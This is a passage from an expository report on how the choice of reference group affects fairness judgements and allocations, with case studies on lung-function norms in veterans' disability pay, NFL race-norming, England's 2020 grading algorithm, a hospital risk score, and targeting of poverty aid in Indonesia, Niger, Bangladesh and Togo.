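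A relief office would find it hard to make its reasons visible in this way. People in Hill can often see which neighbours received a grant, but they can't see those neighbours' bank accounts, which the office has good reason to keep private. Recipients of benefits are therefore mostly like the men whose output was hard to compare. Some needs, such as repairs to a flooded house, are easier to see, and grants for those may cause less resentment.

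The men did not insist that pay match output. In teams with equal pay, a very productive man earned the same as a slow one, yet these teams behaved no differently when the gap in output was large or obvious. Under a strict rule of equal pay for equal output, this equal wage would be unfair to the faster man. People seem to demand a reason for unequal pay more readily than for equal pay, at least when they are men doing temporary work for a flat wage.

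### What people have got used to

A person's own past can also be the comparison, as in the photocopying shop example. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler suggested that people can come to accept terms they once thought unfair, but a survey about an imaginary shop can't show that happening.

Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, produced this kind of adaptation in three related laboratory experiments in Zurich with 444 subjects. In the main one, a proposer offered a responder a division of 100 chips. Each chip was worth three times as much money to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money would have given the responder 75 chips.

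For 15 rounds, some responders had two proposers competing for their agreement, and the average offer was 78 chips. Other responders competed with each other for a single proposer's offer, and the average offer was 31 chips. For another 15 rounds, everyone played the ordinary ultimatum game in pairs, without competition. Before seeing each offer in these rounds, the responder stated the smallest number of chips they would accept.

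In the first of these rounds, responders who were used to poor offers wanted at least 36 chips on average, while those used to good offers wanted at least 49. These minimums were worth about 16% and 24% of the total money. Both groups were now playing the same game, and they had been randomly assigned to their starting markets. About half of the difference remained after 15 rounds.

To explain it, Herz and Taubinsky used a version of the Fehr–Schmidt model in which people feel entitled to some share r of the total money. If they get less, they lose b units of utility for every unit by which they fall short. An offer of x chips gives the responder x and the proposer 3 × (100 − x), a total of 300 − 2x. The responder gets nothing by refusing, and so will accept if

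x − b × [r × (300 − 2x) − x] ≥ 0

The smallest acceptable offer is therefore

x = 300br / (1 + b + 2br)

With b at 0.67, an entitlement of 39% gives a minimum of about 36 chips, and an entitlement of 61% gives about 49. On this reading, poor offers lowered the share people thought they were owed. But the same minimums would result if everyone felt entitled to half and only b changed, from 0.94 after good offers to 0.46 after bad ones. In that case, people used to bad offers still recognise an unfair deal but mind it less.

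Herz and Taubinsky's data can't separate these explanations. The difference would matter to an agency because a claimant who has stopped objecting to a low award might still call it unfair if asked.

The other two experiments separated what people had received from what they had seen. In one, subjects swapped roles halfway through, so a new responder might have earned little while seeing other people receive generous offers. In the other, everyone saw the average offer in both markets. Herz and Taubinsky attribute between half and three-quarters of the effect to the offers people had observed, and the rest to their own earnings. Much of the apparent comparison with one's own past is therefore a comparison with what other people were getting at the time. The Port household whose income fell from 200 to 110 may judge its new income partly by what it used to have and partly by what was normal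 around it then.

The subjects were mostly students, and the whole session took about 75 minutes. If about 15 minutes of bad offers can lower what people will accept, years of low benefits might lower it further, but these experiments don't test that. People with rent to pay might adapt less easily than students dividing chips.

### Ranks in the world

Comparisons with people abroad have received less attention. In *Your Place in the World* (2022), Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia studied a representative sample of Germans and told some of them their household's true rank in the world's income distribution. Participants had underestimated their rank, but correcting the mistake did not change their support for policies to reduce global inequality.

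This fits the weak results for national rank in Finland, since the world is an even wider group. But the Finns judged their own incomes, while the Germans gave their views on policy. People who learn that they are among the world's richest might feel a stronger duty to help but also worry more about what helping would cost them, and the two reactions could cancel out. A rich country is also an unusual place to test this, because news about global rank is nearly always good there.

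### Fewer complaints without fairer awards

An office that only wanted fewer complaints could exploit most of these results without improving any award. For example, the Port household with an income of 110 outranks 25% of the households in Port and 62.5% of all eight. If it had guessed 50% for both, and Finns' reactions to municipal and national ranks applied here, learning the first figure would lower its sense that its income was fair by about 0.16 standard deviations, and learning the second would raise it by about 0.13. Both figures are true, and the household's income is the same either way. The office could also keep awards secret, or pay so little for so long that people stopped expecting more.

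Using the experiments to rank the groups by importance is much harder. Only the Finnish study assigned people at random to a range of groups and asked them all the same questions. The Indian experiment found the largest effects, but it changed real wages among men who sat together all day, while Card and colleagues sent an email that many people ignored. The larger effects in India therefore don't prove that teammates matter more than departmental colleagues, let alone more than neighbours.

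An experiment that gives people information also reveals little about those who already have it. A woman who knows exactly where she stands in her occupation may care about it intensely, but telling her again should change nothing, so she would count as unaffected by the information. For the same reason, a group whose members talk openly about money could look unimportant in such an experiment because everyone already makes the comparison.

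Most people also answered soon after getting the news. The Finns answered within the same survey, and the Californians within days or weeks of the email. Among the Indian workers, however, the effects of unequal pay appeared after the first payday and showed little sign of fading over the remaining weeks. None of these experiments studied people applying for benefits, whose income may depend on the decision and who often can't leave for a better offer as an unhappy employee can.

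Even perfect measurements of these reactions would not show which comparison an agency ought to use. In Zurich, chance alone decided who had received good or bad offers, so neither group had earned a larger share or needed one more. Yet the group that had received good offers demanded about a third more than the other for the same part in the same game. If the two groups had equal claims, an agency that set awards by what people would accept would pay one group less only because it had received bad offers before.

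## Records of schemes where the reference population decided the award

Even when awards don't depend on what people would accept, a scheme can pay some people less by scoring them against a group whose members already did worse. The score measures how far a person is from the norm in a reference population, and a cut-off determines the money, treatment or grade they receive. If poor health or schooling has already lowered the group's results, its members have to do even worse to qualify for help.

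### Lung tests and veterans' disability pay

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. One of its main readings, FEV1, is the volume in the first second. Healthy people vary a great deal, so laboratories compare the reading with the average for healthy people of the same age, sex and height and, until recently, the same race:

percent of predicted = 100 × measured value / predicted value

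The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses this percentage to rate lung disability.

| FEV1, percent of predicted | Disability rating |
|---|---|
| 71–80 | 10% |
| 56–70 | 30% |
| 40–55 | 60% |
| Below 40 | 100% |

A veteran can also qualify through the ratio of FEV1 to the total volume of air blown out. That test needs no reference population, because both numbers come from the same person.

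Suppose the predicted FEV1 for men of a certain age and height is 3.5 litres if they are White, 3.0 litres if they are Black, and 3.25 litres under a pooled norm that ignores race. The table shows the scores and ratings for two readings.

| Measured FEV1 | White veteran, race-specific norm | Black veteran, race-specific norm | Either veteran, pooled norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 litres | 63% (rated 30%) | 73% (rated 10%) | 68% (rated 30%) |
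| 2.4 litres | 69% (rated 30%) | 80% (rated 10%) | 74% (rated 10%) |

The pooled norm raises the Black veteran's rating at 2.2 litres and lowers the White veteran's at 2.4 litres. Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* describes a worker with severe symptoms whose results were all normal while the laboratory recorded him as Black. After he told his doctors that one of his parents was White, they changed the entry, and the same measurements then indicated significant disability.

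In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended a pooled norm. Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, explain that its designers used the same sample as for the race-specific norms, 74,187 people from 33 countries who had never smoked and had no respiratory symptoms. The designers dropped race from the formula and gave extra weight to groups with few members in the sample. The pooled norm still compares each patient with a particular group, and different weights would give a different average. When Moffett and colleagues applied it to 8,431 patients at one hospital, the share of Black patients classed as having restricted lungs rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, and the share of White patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

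### How much money would move

James Diao and his colleagues used data on 369,077 people to study a complete switch to the pooled norm. They estimated that disability pay could change for 413,000 veterans, Harvard Public Health reports. Black veterans would receive $1.1 billion a year more in total (17%), and White veterans just over $500 million less (about 1%). The 216,000 Black veterans who gained would get an average of about $5,100 a year more, and the 150,000 White veterans who lost would get about $3,500 less. These projections are imprecise because they came from a national health survey with about 17,000 usable lung tests. The total gain for Black veterans could plausibly be between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion.

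Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that the VA has questioned the estimates and expects a smaller effect. The team's percentages support that doubt. If $1.1 billion is 17% of the payments to Black veterans and $0.5 billion is about 1% of the payments to White veterans, the team must have assumed that the VA pays more than $50 billion a year for lung conditions. Good Morning America puts the department's total spending on disability programmes in 2025 at $195 billion, and respiratory conditions make up less than 5% of the disabilities it compensates. The likely explanation is that Diao's team applied the rating table to everyone in the survey who had served, whereas the VA pays only veterans who make a claim and whose condition is connected to their service.

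The estimates for individual veterans look more reliable. *The Impact of Changing Race-Specific Equations for Lung Function Tests among Veterans* (2024) used the records of 44,892 veterans with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It found that some Black veterans could gain about $400 a month and that White veterans could lose about $590. Over a year, the gain is close to Diao's average gain, and the loss is twice his average loss. The main doubt is therefore how many veterans the switch would affect.

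The lower score that helps a Black veteran claim disability pay can hurt a Black job applicant. Diao's team estimated that about 750,000 Black adults might no longer meet the lung standard for firefighters, though most of them presumably don't plan to apply. Surgeons also use lung scores to judge who can survive lung cancer surgery. In January 2024, after about 30% of its laboratories had adopted the pooled norm, the VA paused the switch because a study suggested that the change would make surgeons less likely to recommend surgery to Black patients. During the pause, two veterans with identical readings could get different scores depending on which laboratory tested them.

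### What accuracy can say about the two norms

Diao's team also tested how well each norm predicted symptoms, hospital stays, new lung disease and death. They used the C statistic, which for death is the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had a worse lung score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For death from any cause within ten years, the C statistic was 0.620 under both norms. The C statistics for the two norms differed by at most 0.011 on any outcome.

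The C statistic depends only on the order of people's scores. If a new norm lowers every Black patient's score or raises every White patient's score by about the same proportion, the order within each group stays the same. Only comparisons between a Black patient and a White patient can change. But disability pay depends on whether a score is above or below a cutoff, so a new norm can change payments a lot while hardly affecting the C statistic.

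When Diao's team looked at a single cut-off instead, the pooled norm identified more true cases among Black participants but also flagged more people who didn't have the outcome. Among White participants, it identified fewer true cases and flagged fewer people without the outcome. Choosing between the norms therefore means deciding how many false positives to accept for each extra case found, and the right number may differ between disability pay and cancer surgery.

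Later research has examined whether the patients whose results changed were really ill. Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, followed 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital. If the pooled norm is right, Black patients whom it reclassifies as abnormal should lose lung function faster than those who are normal under both norms. The reclassified patients' FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% for Black patients who were normal under both norms and 1.89% for those abnormal under both. White patients whom the pooled norm reclassified as normal declined at about the same rate as other White patients with normal lungs.

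These results favour the pooled norm only weakly. The differences were not statistically significant, and only 110 Black patients had their FEV1 reclassified. But by the total volume of air blown out, the reclassified Black patients declined no faster than those with normal lungs. Vyas and colleagues suggest that some of the sickest patients may have died or dropped out, which would make the remaining patients look healthier.

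*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* describes growing evidence that the pooled norm predicts breathlessness, quality of life and death at least as well as the race-specific norms do. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* is less favourable to the pooled norm and reports a false-positive rate of 15% when it is used to identify restricted lungs. But that rate assumes the race-specific result is correct, so it only measures how often the two norms disagree.

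The word "healthy" is also a problem. Black people's average readings are lower, and according to Nirav Bhakta, who helped lead the work on the Thoracic Society's recommendation, nobody knows why. Poor nutrition before birth and polluted air can both reduce lung function in people who have no symptoms, and a race-specific norm counts any such damage as normal.

### Whether any norm should decide disability

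Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, argue that the main problem is that a lung score is a poor guide to whether someone can work, and that changing the norm doesn't fix this. In the mid-20th century, the US Social Security Administration considered exercise tests the best measure of a person's capacity for work. It couldn't run thousands of them, so it estimated the results from spirometry. Early studies found that the estimates could differ from measured exercise capacity by as much as 150%. In 1965 the American Medical Association published a guide that graded partial impairment by percentages of a reference average, without evidence that those percentages matched people's ability to work.

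A 1974 study of 244 asbestos workers helped to establish separate lung-capacity norms for Black and White workers, because its healthy Black workers had lower average readings than its healthy White workers. The study also found no racial difference in the lung capacity that men needed to reach a given level of exercise, which could have led to a single standard. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning used race-specific criteria to argue that Black workers in Baltimore were not impaired enough to join a lawsuit over asbestos. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

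Spirometry can also miss serious illness, whichever reference population is used. PBS's *VA faces urgent calls to fix benefits for vets* reports that people severely impaired by constrictive bronchiolitis, a disease of the small airways, tend to get normal results on standard tests. The VA still proposed relying mainly on lung-function tests to decide their compensation.

The steps in the rating table create another problem. A drop from 71% to 70% of the predicted value raises a veteran's rating from 10% to 30%, an increase worth about $4,100 a year at 2023 rates. A small error in the reading can therefore matter as much as the choice of norm, and readings depend partly on how hard the patient blows. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest treating lung function as continuous and giving more weight to symptoms and to what a person can do. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) likewise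 call for a review of decisions based on thresholds, because all reference equations have limitations.

The rules have changed more slowly than medical opinion. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a small US survey published in 2026, 64% of respondents preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. When Khazanchi and colleagues reviewed the rules in July 2025, VA regulations and those of two federal workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations in certain programmes. Most states use some edition of the AMA's guide for injured workers' claims, and its latest edition still recommended race-based equations. The guide's editors had agreed to drop them a year earlier but had not yet published the change. Social Security already uses one standard for all races.

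A veteran's own earlier reading, if one was taken, would sometimes be more informative than any norm. Someone who blew 4.5 litres on joining the army and now blows 3.2 has lost 29%, partly through ageing, but still scores 98% against a pooled norm of 3.25.

### NFL players with no earlier score

In 2013, the National Football League (NFL) agreed to compensate retired American football players for brain diseases linked to concussions. To claim for dementia, a player had to show that his mental ability had declined, but the scheme had no test results from before his injuries. It therefore estimated his earlier ability, often using his race.

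Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, challenged the method in court in 2020. Henry and Davenport, in *Brief in Support of Motion for Relief Under Article XXVII*, give one side's account, but much of their description quotes the settlement itself. First, a clinician classified the player's earlier ability as below average, average or above average. The clinician could base this on a word-reading test, on personal details including race, or on both. The lower the category, the worse the player's current scores had to be. Then the clinician converted each current score into a T-score:

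T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

The guide referred clinicians to norms with separate reference populations for Black and White people. Suppose the White group's mean is 48, the Black group's is 40, and both have a standard deviation of 10. A raw score of 30 then gives a White player a T-score of 32 and a Black player a T-score of 40. If early dementia requires a score about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, the cut-off is a T-score of 32.5, so only the White player meets it. The Black player would need a raw score below 22.5.

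The gap in this example is realistic. On one of Davenport's tests, the adjustment changed his score by almost a standard deviation. The scheme had approved his claim without the adjustment, but the NFL appealed, arguing that he showed no impairment in any area under the race-based norms. Henry's first examiner found him impaired, but the administrators rejected the claim for using the wrong norms. After a second examination that adjusted for race, he missed the threshold by one point on one test.

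The league told Axios, in *Fighting racial bias in NFL brain injury payouts*, that the adjustments were meant to avoid diagnosing healthy people as impaired. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* points out that someone whose score is average for their background can indeed look abnormal when compared with the whole nation. Under a national norm, a player who had always scored 30 could receive money without having declined. But a race-specific norm underestimates the decline of a Black player who used to score 50, because it assumes he started near 40.

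Unlike a doctor, a formula with a fixed cut-off can't look for signs of which mistake is more likely in a particular patient. Each player also belonged to many groups besides his racial one, so the scheme faced the reference class problem of which group to compare him with. According to Axios, the norms came from a small group of Black people in San Diego, who may have had little in common with retired professional athletes.

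The NFL agreed in 2021 to stop using race norms, according to Lieff Cabraser's *NFL Ends Race-Norming* (2021). A year later the claims administrator reported on 646 Black men whose tests it had rescored. According to WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022), 61 men now qualified for dementia awards averaging more than $600,000, and nearly 250 with milder impairment qualified for up to $35,000 in testing and treatment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the same news agency story, under the same title, gives 51 awards instead of 61.

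Slightly more than half of the men still got nothing, even though they had met the other criteria and so had the best chance of success. Claims Journal (2022) also describes a player who died at 57 and whose claim would still have failed under the new formula. Rescoring showed how many awards depended on the norm, but nobody could tell how many of the new awards were correct because the players' earlier scores were unrecoverable.

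### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of Covid-19, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades another way. For each subject, schools predicted every pupil's grade and ranked the pupils. For large groups, Ofqual's algorithm did not use the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should receive and assigned them in rank order, starting from the top.

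Ofqual published the formula in an interim report on results day. In simpler notation, a school's share of a grade was

share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, and q is the share of this year's pupils expected to get it, given their earlier exam results. p is the same prediction for the school's past pupils, and r is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

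Suppose 10% of a school's past pupils got an A* or A, the two highest grades, in a subject. Pupils' earlier results predict those grades for 18% of this year's class and 14% of the past pupils, and every pupil has earlier results on record. The school's share is then 10 + 18 − 14 = 14%, or about three pupils in a class of 20. The pupil ranked fourth can get a B at best. If that pupil has outstanding earlier results, those results slightly raise the share for the whole class but give the pupil no extra benefit.

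The results of a handful of past pupils are a poor guide to the next few, so Ofqual treated small groups differently. For groups of about five pupils or fewer, it used the teachers' predicted grades. For groups of between about five and 15, it combined those predictions with the algorithm's results. This was statistically reasonable, but teachers' predictions were generous on average, and private schools tend to have smaller classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

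A-level results came out on 13 August, and about 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, especially those with good records at schools with poor past results. Four days later the government and Ofqual backed down and let each pupil keep the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's prediction.

The algorithm was probably better than the teachers at estimating how many pupils nationally would have earned top grades. About 25% of A-level grades were A or A* in 2019, compared with about 28% under the algorithm and about 38% after the switch to teachers' grades. The algorithm was much less reliable for individual pupils. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results, it reproduced the exact grade roughly 60% of the time in many large A-level subjects. Even that figure overstated its accuracy, because Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019 and ranked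 pupils by their real exam marks.

The pupils' main complaint was that the algorithm based their grades largely on the results of pupils who had already left. Better predictions would not have fixed this. An exam gives someone at a school with weak results a chance to do better than anyone there has done before, and the algorithm took most of that chance away.

### Equal risk scores and unequal illness

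American hospitals use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and other staff. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used system at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme.

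Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was well calibrated for cost. But at the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. An auditor who compared only the costs of patients with equal scores would have found little wrong.

The gap arises because, among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this partly to worse access to care and partly to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The software expected the hospital to spend less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient, so it gave the Black patient a lower score.

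In a simulation, researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under a model that predicted cost, and 26.7% under one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

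A hospital that wants to control spending has a reason to predict cost, and the original software did that well. If the programme is for the sickest patients, illness is the better target, but a count of chronic conditions has a similar weakness because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than their records suggest.

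## Field trials of poverty aid ranked by village or by nation

In low-income countries, many of the people governments want to help have informal jobs and no payslips or tax returns, so governments can't rank them by income as in the Hill and Port example. Aid programmes have to estimate who is poor, and the method they choose often limits whom they can compare.

### Formulas, village meetings and digital data

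A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's living standard from easily observed traits, such as what the walls are made of, the number of children and whether there is a motorbike. Statisticians survey a sample of households, measure their consumption, and find the weights on these traits that best predict consumption. Officials then record the same traits for every household. Suppose the formula predicts monthly consumption per person, in thousands of rupiah, as 400, plus 60 for brick walls, plus 90 for a motorbike, minus 40 for each child. A household with brick walls, no motorbike and three children scores 340. It would still score 340 if its main earner fell ill last month, because the formula doesn't include illness. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

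If the formula uses the same weights everywhere, it puts all of a country's households on one scale, and the government can pay everyone who scores below a national cut-off. The government can instead give each village a quota and pay the lowest scorers there, so households compete only with their neighbours.

In community targeting, villagers rank their neighbours by how poor they are. Their ranking can't show whether the poorest household in one village is worse off than the tenth poorest in the next, so someone else has to decide how many grants each village gets.

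Machine-learning systems estimate living standards from data such as phone records or satellite images. Phone records can cover a whole region or country, which makes it easy to rank everyone together and set a single cut-off. Satellite maps usually estimate the wealth of areas, so a rich household and a poor one on the same street get the same score.

### The Indonesian trial

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared a formula with village meetings in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. Each selected household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3 or a little more than a day's wage. The number of payments in each neighbourhood was fixed in advance, at about 30% of households on average, and each neighbourhood was randomly assigned one of three methods for choosing the recipients.

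In 209 neighbourhoods, officials visited every home and recorded 49 traits. A formula turned these into a score, and the lowest scorers received the money. The formula used different weights in each district and on average explained 48% of the variation in consumption.

In another 214 neighbourhoods, residents held a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best-off, and held up cards with the households' names. The residents placed the cards along the string one by one, which took about 1.7 hours on average.

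The remaining 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid method. Residents ranked every household. Officials then visited the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and the formula determined which of them received payments.

A survey team had already measured the consumption of a sample of households. Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a household consuming less than about $2 per person a day received nothing, or one above that line received the payment. Choosing the same number of households at random would have produced an error rate of about 44%. The table's figures for the meetings and the hybrid are the formula's average plus each method's estimated effect.

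| | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, all households | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Non-poor households that received money | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poor households that received nothing | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Correlation with consumption ranking | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with neighbours' private ranking | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
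| Neighbourhood heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

The formula's three-point lead is only weakly significant, and much of it came from households close to the poverty line. The meetings did about as well at finding the very poorest. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme that pays 100,000 rupiah a month. The formula would reduce the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and the meetings to 32.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

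The differences in satisfaction were much larger. In a follow-up survey in one province, 57% of households in formula neighbourhoods said the list had left out someone poor, compared with 38% where residents had held a meeting.

### Why the more accurate method pleased people less

The meetings matched villagers' own idea of who was poor much better than the formula did, and villagers had no list of their neighbours' consumption to check the results against. Before the trial, the survey team had asked residents to rank some of their neighbours in private. The meetings' results correlated more closely with those rankings than the formula's did, and also agreed better with residents' views of their own poverty.

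The villagers' private rankings helped to predict consumption even after Alatas and colleagues took the formula's score into account, so the villagers knew things that the formula left out. They also seem to have cared about things other than consumption. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers at the meetings ranked widows about 11 percentiles lower than others. They ranked a household twice as large about 11 percentiles higher, presumably because large families can share some costs. Neither adjustment was clear in the formula's lists.

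Alatas and colleagues also tested for favouritism by restricting a randomly chosen half of the meetings to a few local leaders. These meetings had about the same error rate as the open ones. In the open meetings, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money than under the formula.

People may also have liked the meetings because of how the decision was made. They were just as satisfied after leaders-only meetings, which few residents attended, so taking part can't be the main reason. Satisfaction also didn't depend on how closely a meeting's list matched the formula's ranking. Perhaps people only needed to know that someone local had decided. Consistent with this, households were no more satisfied with the hybrid than with the formula alone. In the hybrid, residents ranked everyone, but the formula then made the final choice. Fewer complaints are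 therefore weak evidence that the meetings produced a fairer list.

### Larger payments and other countries

A payment of $3 may be too small to argue over. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues report on a later Indonesian trial in which each selected family received almost $1,000 over six years. The programme was for roughly the poorest 6%, and villagers could add or remove names from an initial list produced by a formula. Households chosen with villagers' input consumed about 10% more than those chosen by the formula alone, compared with 6% more in the first trial. Villagers were again more satisfied with the community method, but this time they wanted to change as many names on the list as people in formula villages did, which suggests they liked the process more than the result.

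A trial in Niger had a different result. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, studied 318 villages in a programme that paid about $20 a month for two years. Each village was randomly assigned one of three methods for selecting households: a proxy means test, a formula for predicting food insecurity, or a ranking by three committees of villagers. Households selected by the proxy means test consumed 15% less than those selected by the committees, but there were no consistent differences in food security, assets or child malnutrition.

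Satisfaction was about the same under all three methods. This fits the explanation from Indonesia, because in Niger the committees matched local opinion barely better than the proxy means test did. Of the households the committees chose, neighbours considered 62% to be among the poorest 43%, compared with 59% of those the proxy means test chose.

People's satisfaction depended far more on whether they got the money than on how the programme chose recipients. On a scale from 1 to 4, satisfaction averaged 3.7 among recipients and 2.9 among non-recipients. Non-recipients were more likely to support using a formula again than using the committees again, even though they reported more undeserving recipients under the proxy means test. They may have distrusted the committees, since nearly half of all respondents thought members might try to benefit themselves.

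In southern Bangladesh, village meetings did little better than chance at identifying the poorest households. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared several ways to find the poorest 21% for a payment of about $300. The meetings identified 26% of them, phone records 32% and a proxy means test 52%. The meetings took place about eight months after the consumption survey, so some households' circumstances may have changed, though probably not enough to explain such a weak result.

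The meetings were also no better than the phone records at matching people's views of their own wealth, so a different idea of poverty doesn't seem to explain the result either. Neighbours' private ratings were more accurate than the meetings, which suggests that group discussion lost some of what people knew.

Evidence is mixed on the common claim that villagers notice sudden misfortunes that a formula misses. In *How much do our neighbors really know?*, an experiment in Central Java, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) found little evidence that neighbours' knowledge reflects temporary shocks any better than a formula does. In Niger, the committees were slightly less likely than the proxy means test to leave out poor households that had suffered recent shocks.

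Local leaders may still do better with some freedom than with rigid rules. In October 2026 the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Who gets what?* described an experiment in 180 Ethiopian communities. Leaders with flexible criteria reached more of the poorer and conflict-affected households that fixed rules tended to miss. When researchers cut the budget, leaders mostly kept paying the same number of households and gave each one less. Spreading money this way makes the exact ranking less important, but it also leaves less for the households in greatest need.

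### Comparison group, idea of need and favouritism

A formula and a village meeting may choose different households because they use different comparison groups or definitions of need, not necessarily because of local favouritism.

The comparison group can change the result even if every household's score stays the same. In the main Indonesian comparison, all three methods used the same neighbourhood quotas, so households competed only with their neighbours. Alatas and colleagues estimated that without those quotas, the formula's lead over the meetings would have been 6 percentage points instead of 3. Letting the formula compare households across neighbourhoods would therefore have improved the result about as much as replacing the meetings with the formula did.

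Village budgets can have the same effect. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Indonesian villages chose over 8 million households for cash payments, according to Sumarto and colleagues. The money came from national grants, about 69% of which was divided equally among villages regardless of population. Suppose two villages can each afford 40 payments. A village of 200 households can pay its poorest 20%, but a village of 400 can pay only its poorest 10%. A household poorer than 85% of its neighbours gets money in the first village and nothing in the second, even if both villages judge need the same way and neither favours anyone.

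Changing the definition of need, by contrast, changes the order of households within the same group. For example, a programme might rank widows lower at a given level of consumption. The order also depends on whether the programme looks for lasting or temporary hardship. *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?* simulated targeting for each kind of hardship with data from Niger. A proxy means test was better at finding households that stayed poor, while a method used by humanitarian agencies was better at finding those that were temporarily short of food.

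A programme can adopt villagers' idea of need without letting them choose the recipients. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) proposes collecting rankings from a small sample of communities, fitting a formula's weights to those rankings, and using the formula elsewhere. Villagers then can't favour their relatives when aid is allocated by the formula. But the villagers in the sample ranked only their own neighbours, so the weights may not be right for comparing households in rich and poor villages.

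Favouritism means helping particular people more than the shared idea of need supports. The committees in Niger give the clearest example. After Premand and Schnitzer accounted for living standards, the leaders' committee was 14 percentage points more likely to select its members' households than other households, and the mixed committee 20 points. The women's committee showed no significant bias. Averaging the three committees' rankings reduced the advantage to about 8 points, and members' relatives had no clear advantage.

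Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. GlobalDev mentions research in Indonesia that found favouritism had only a small effect on who received aid, and research in Malawi that found it existed but did not make the selection less accurate.

An auditor could separate these effects by first running the formula with the village quotas, which removes the difference in comparison group. If the remaining disagreements follow traits such as widowhood across the whole village, the villagers probably have a different idea of need from the formula's. If the disagreements mostly benefit the people who drew up the list, favouritism is more likely.

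### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

In 2021 the charity GiveDirectly and the government of Togo ran a cash programme that screened about 207,000 households and aimed to pay the poorest 29%. In its phone-based method, a machine-learning model is trained on a survey of some households' consumption to predict consumption from phone use, such as how often people make calls or add credit. The model then estimates the consumption of everyone else with phone records.

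Aiken and colleagues compared this method with others, using a national survey and phone records from 2018, before the programme began. They also tested phone records in the Bangladesh programme, which GiveDirectly ran with the government in 2023. The table shows the share of the poorest households that each method found.

| Method | Togo, poorest 29% | Bangladesh, poorest 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 21% |
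| Ranking by area only | 48% | 24% |
| Village meetings | not tested | 26% |
| Phone records | 50% | 32% |
| Proxy means test | 63% | 52% |

Using phone records to select aid recipients missed half of the poorest households in Togo and about two-thirds in Bangladesh. In Togo, this method worked barely better than ranking cantons (small administrative areas) and treating everyone in a canton alike.

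Part of the gap between the countries comes from the comparison group. The Togo data covered the whole nation, where living standards vary widely, while the Bangladesh programme covered three sub-districts where most people had similar incomes. The poorest are easier to pick out when they differ more from everyone else. When Aiken and colleagues repeated the Bangladesh test within each neighbourhood, every method became less accurate, but the order of the three main methods stayed the same. Comparing households across neighbourhoods therefore doesn't fully explain why the village meetings did badly.

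Togo's figures also left out households without a matching phone record. The Bangladesh analysis included such households but ranked them last for payment. That did little harm there, since the 4% without phones were no poorer on average than the rest, but it could be a serious mistake elsewhere. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, found that phone-based selection remained accurate if households without phones counted as extremely poor, but did badly otherwise.

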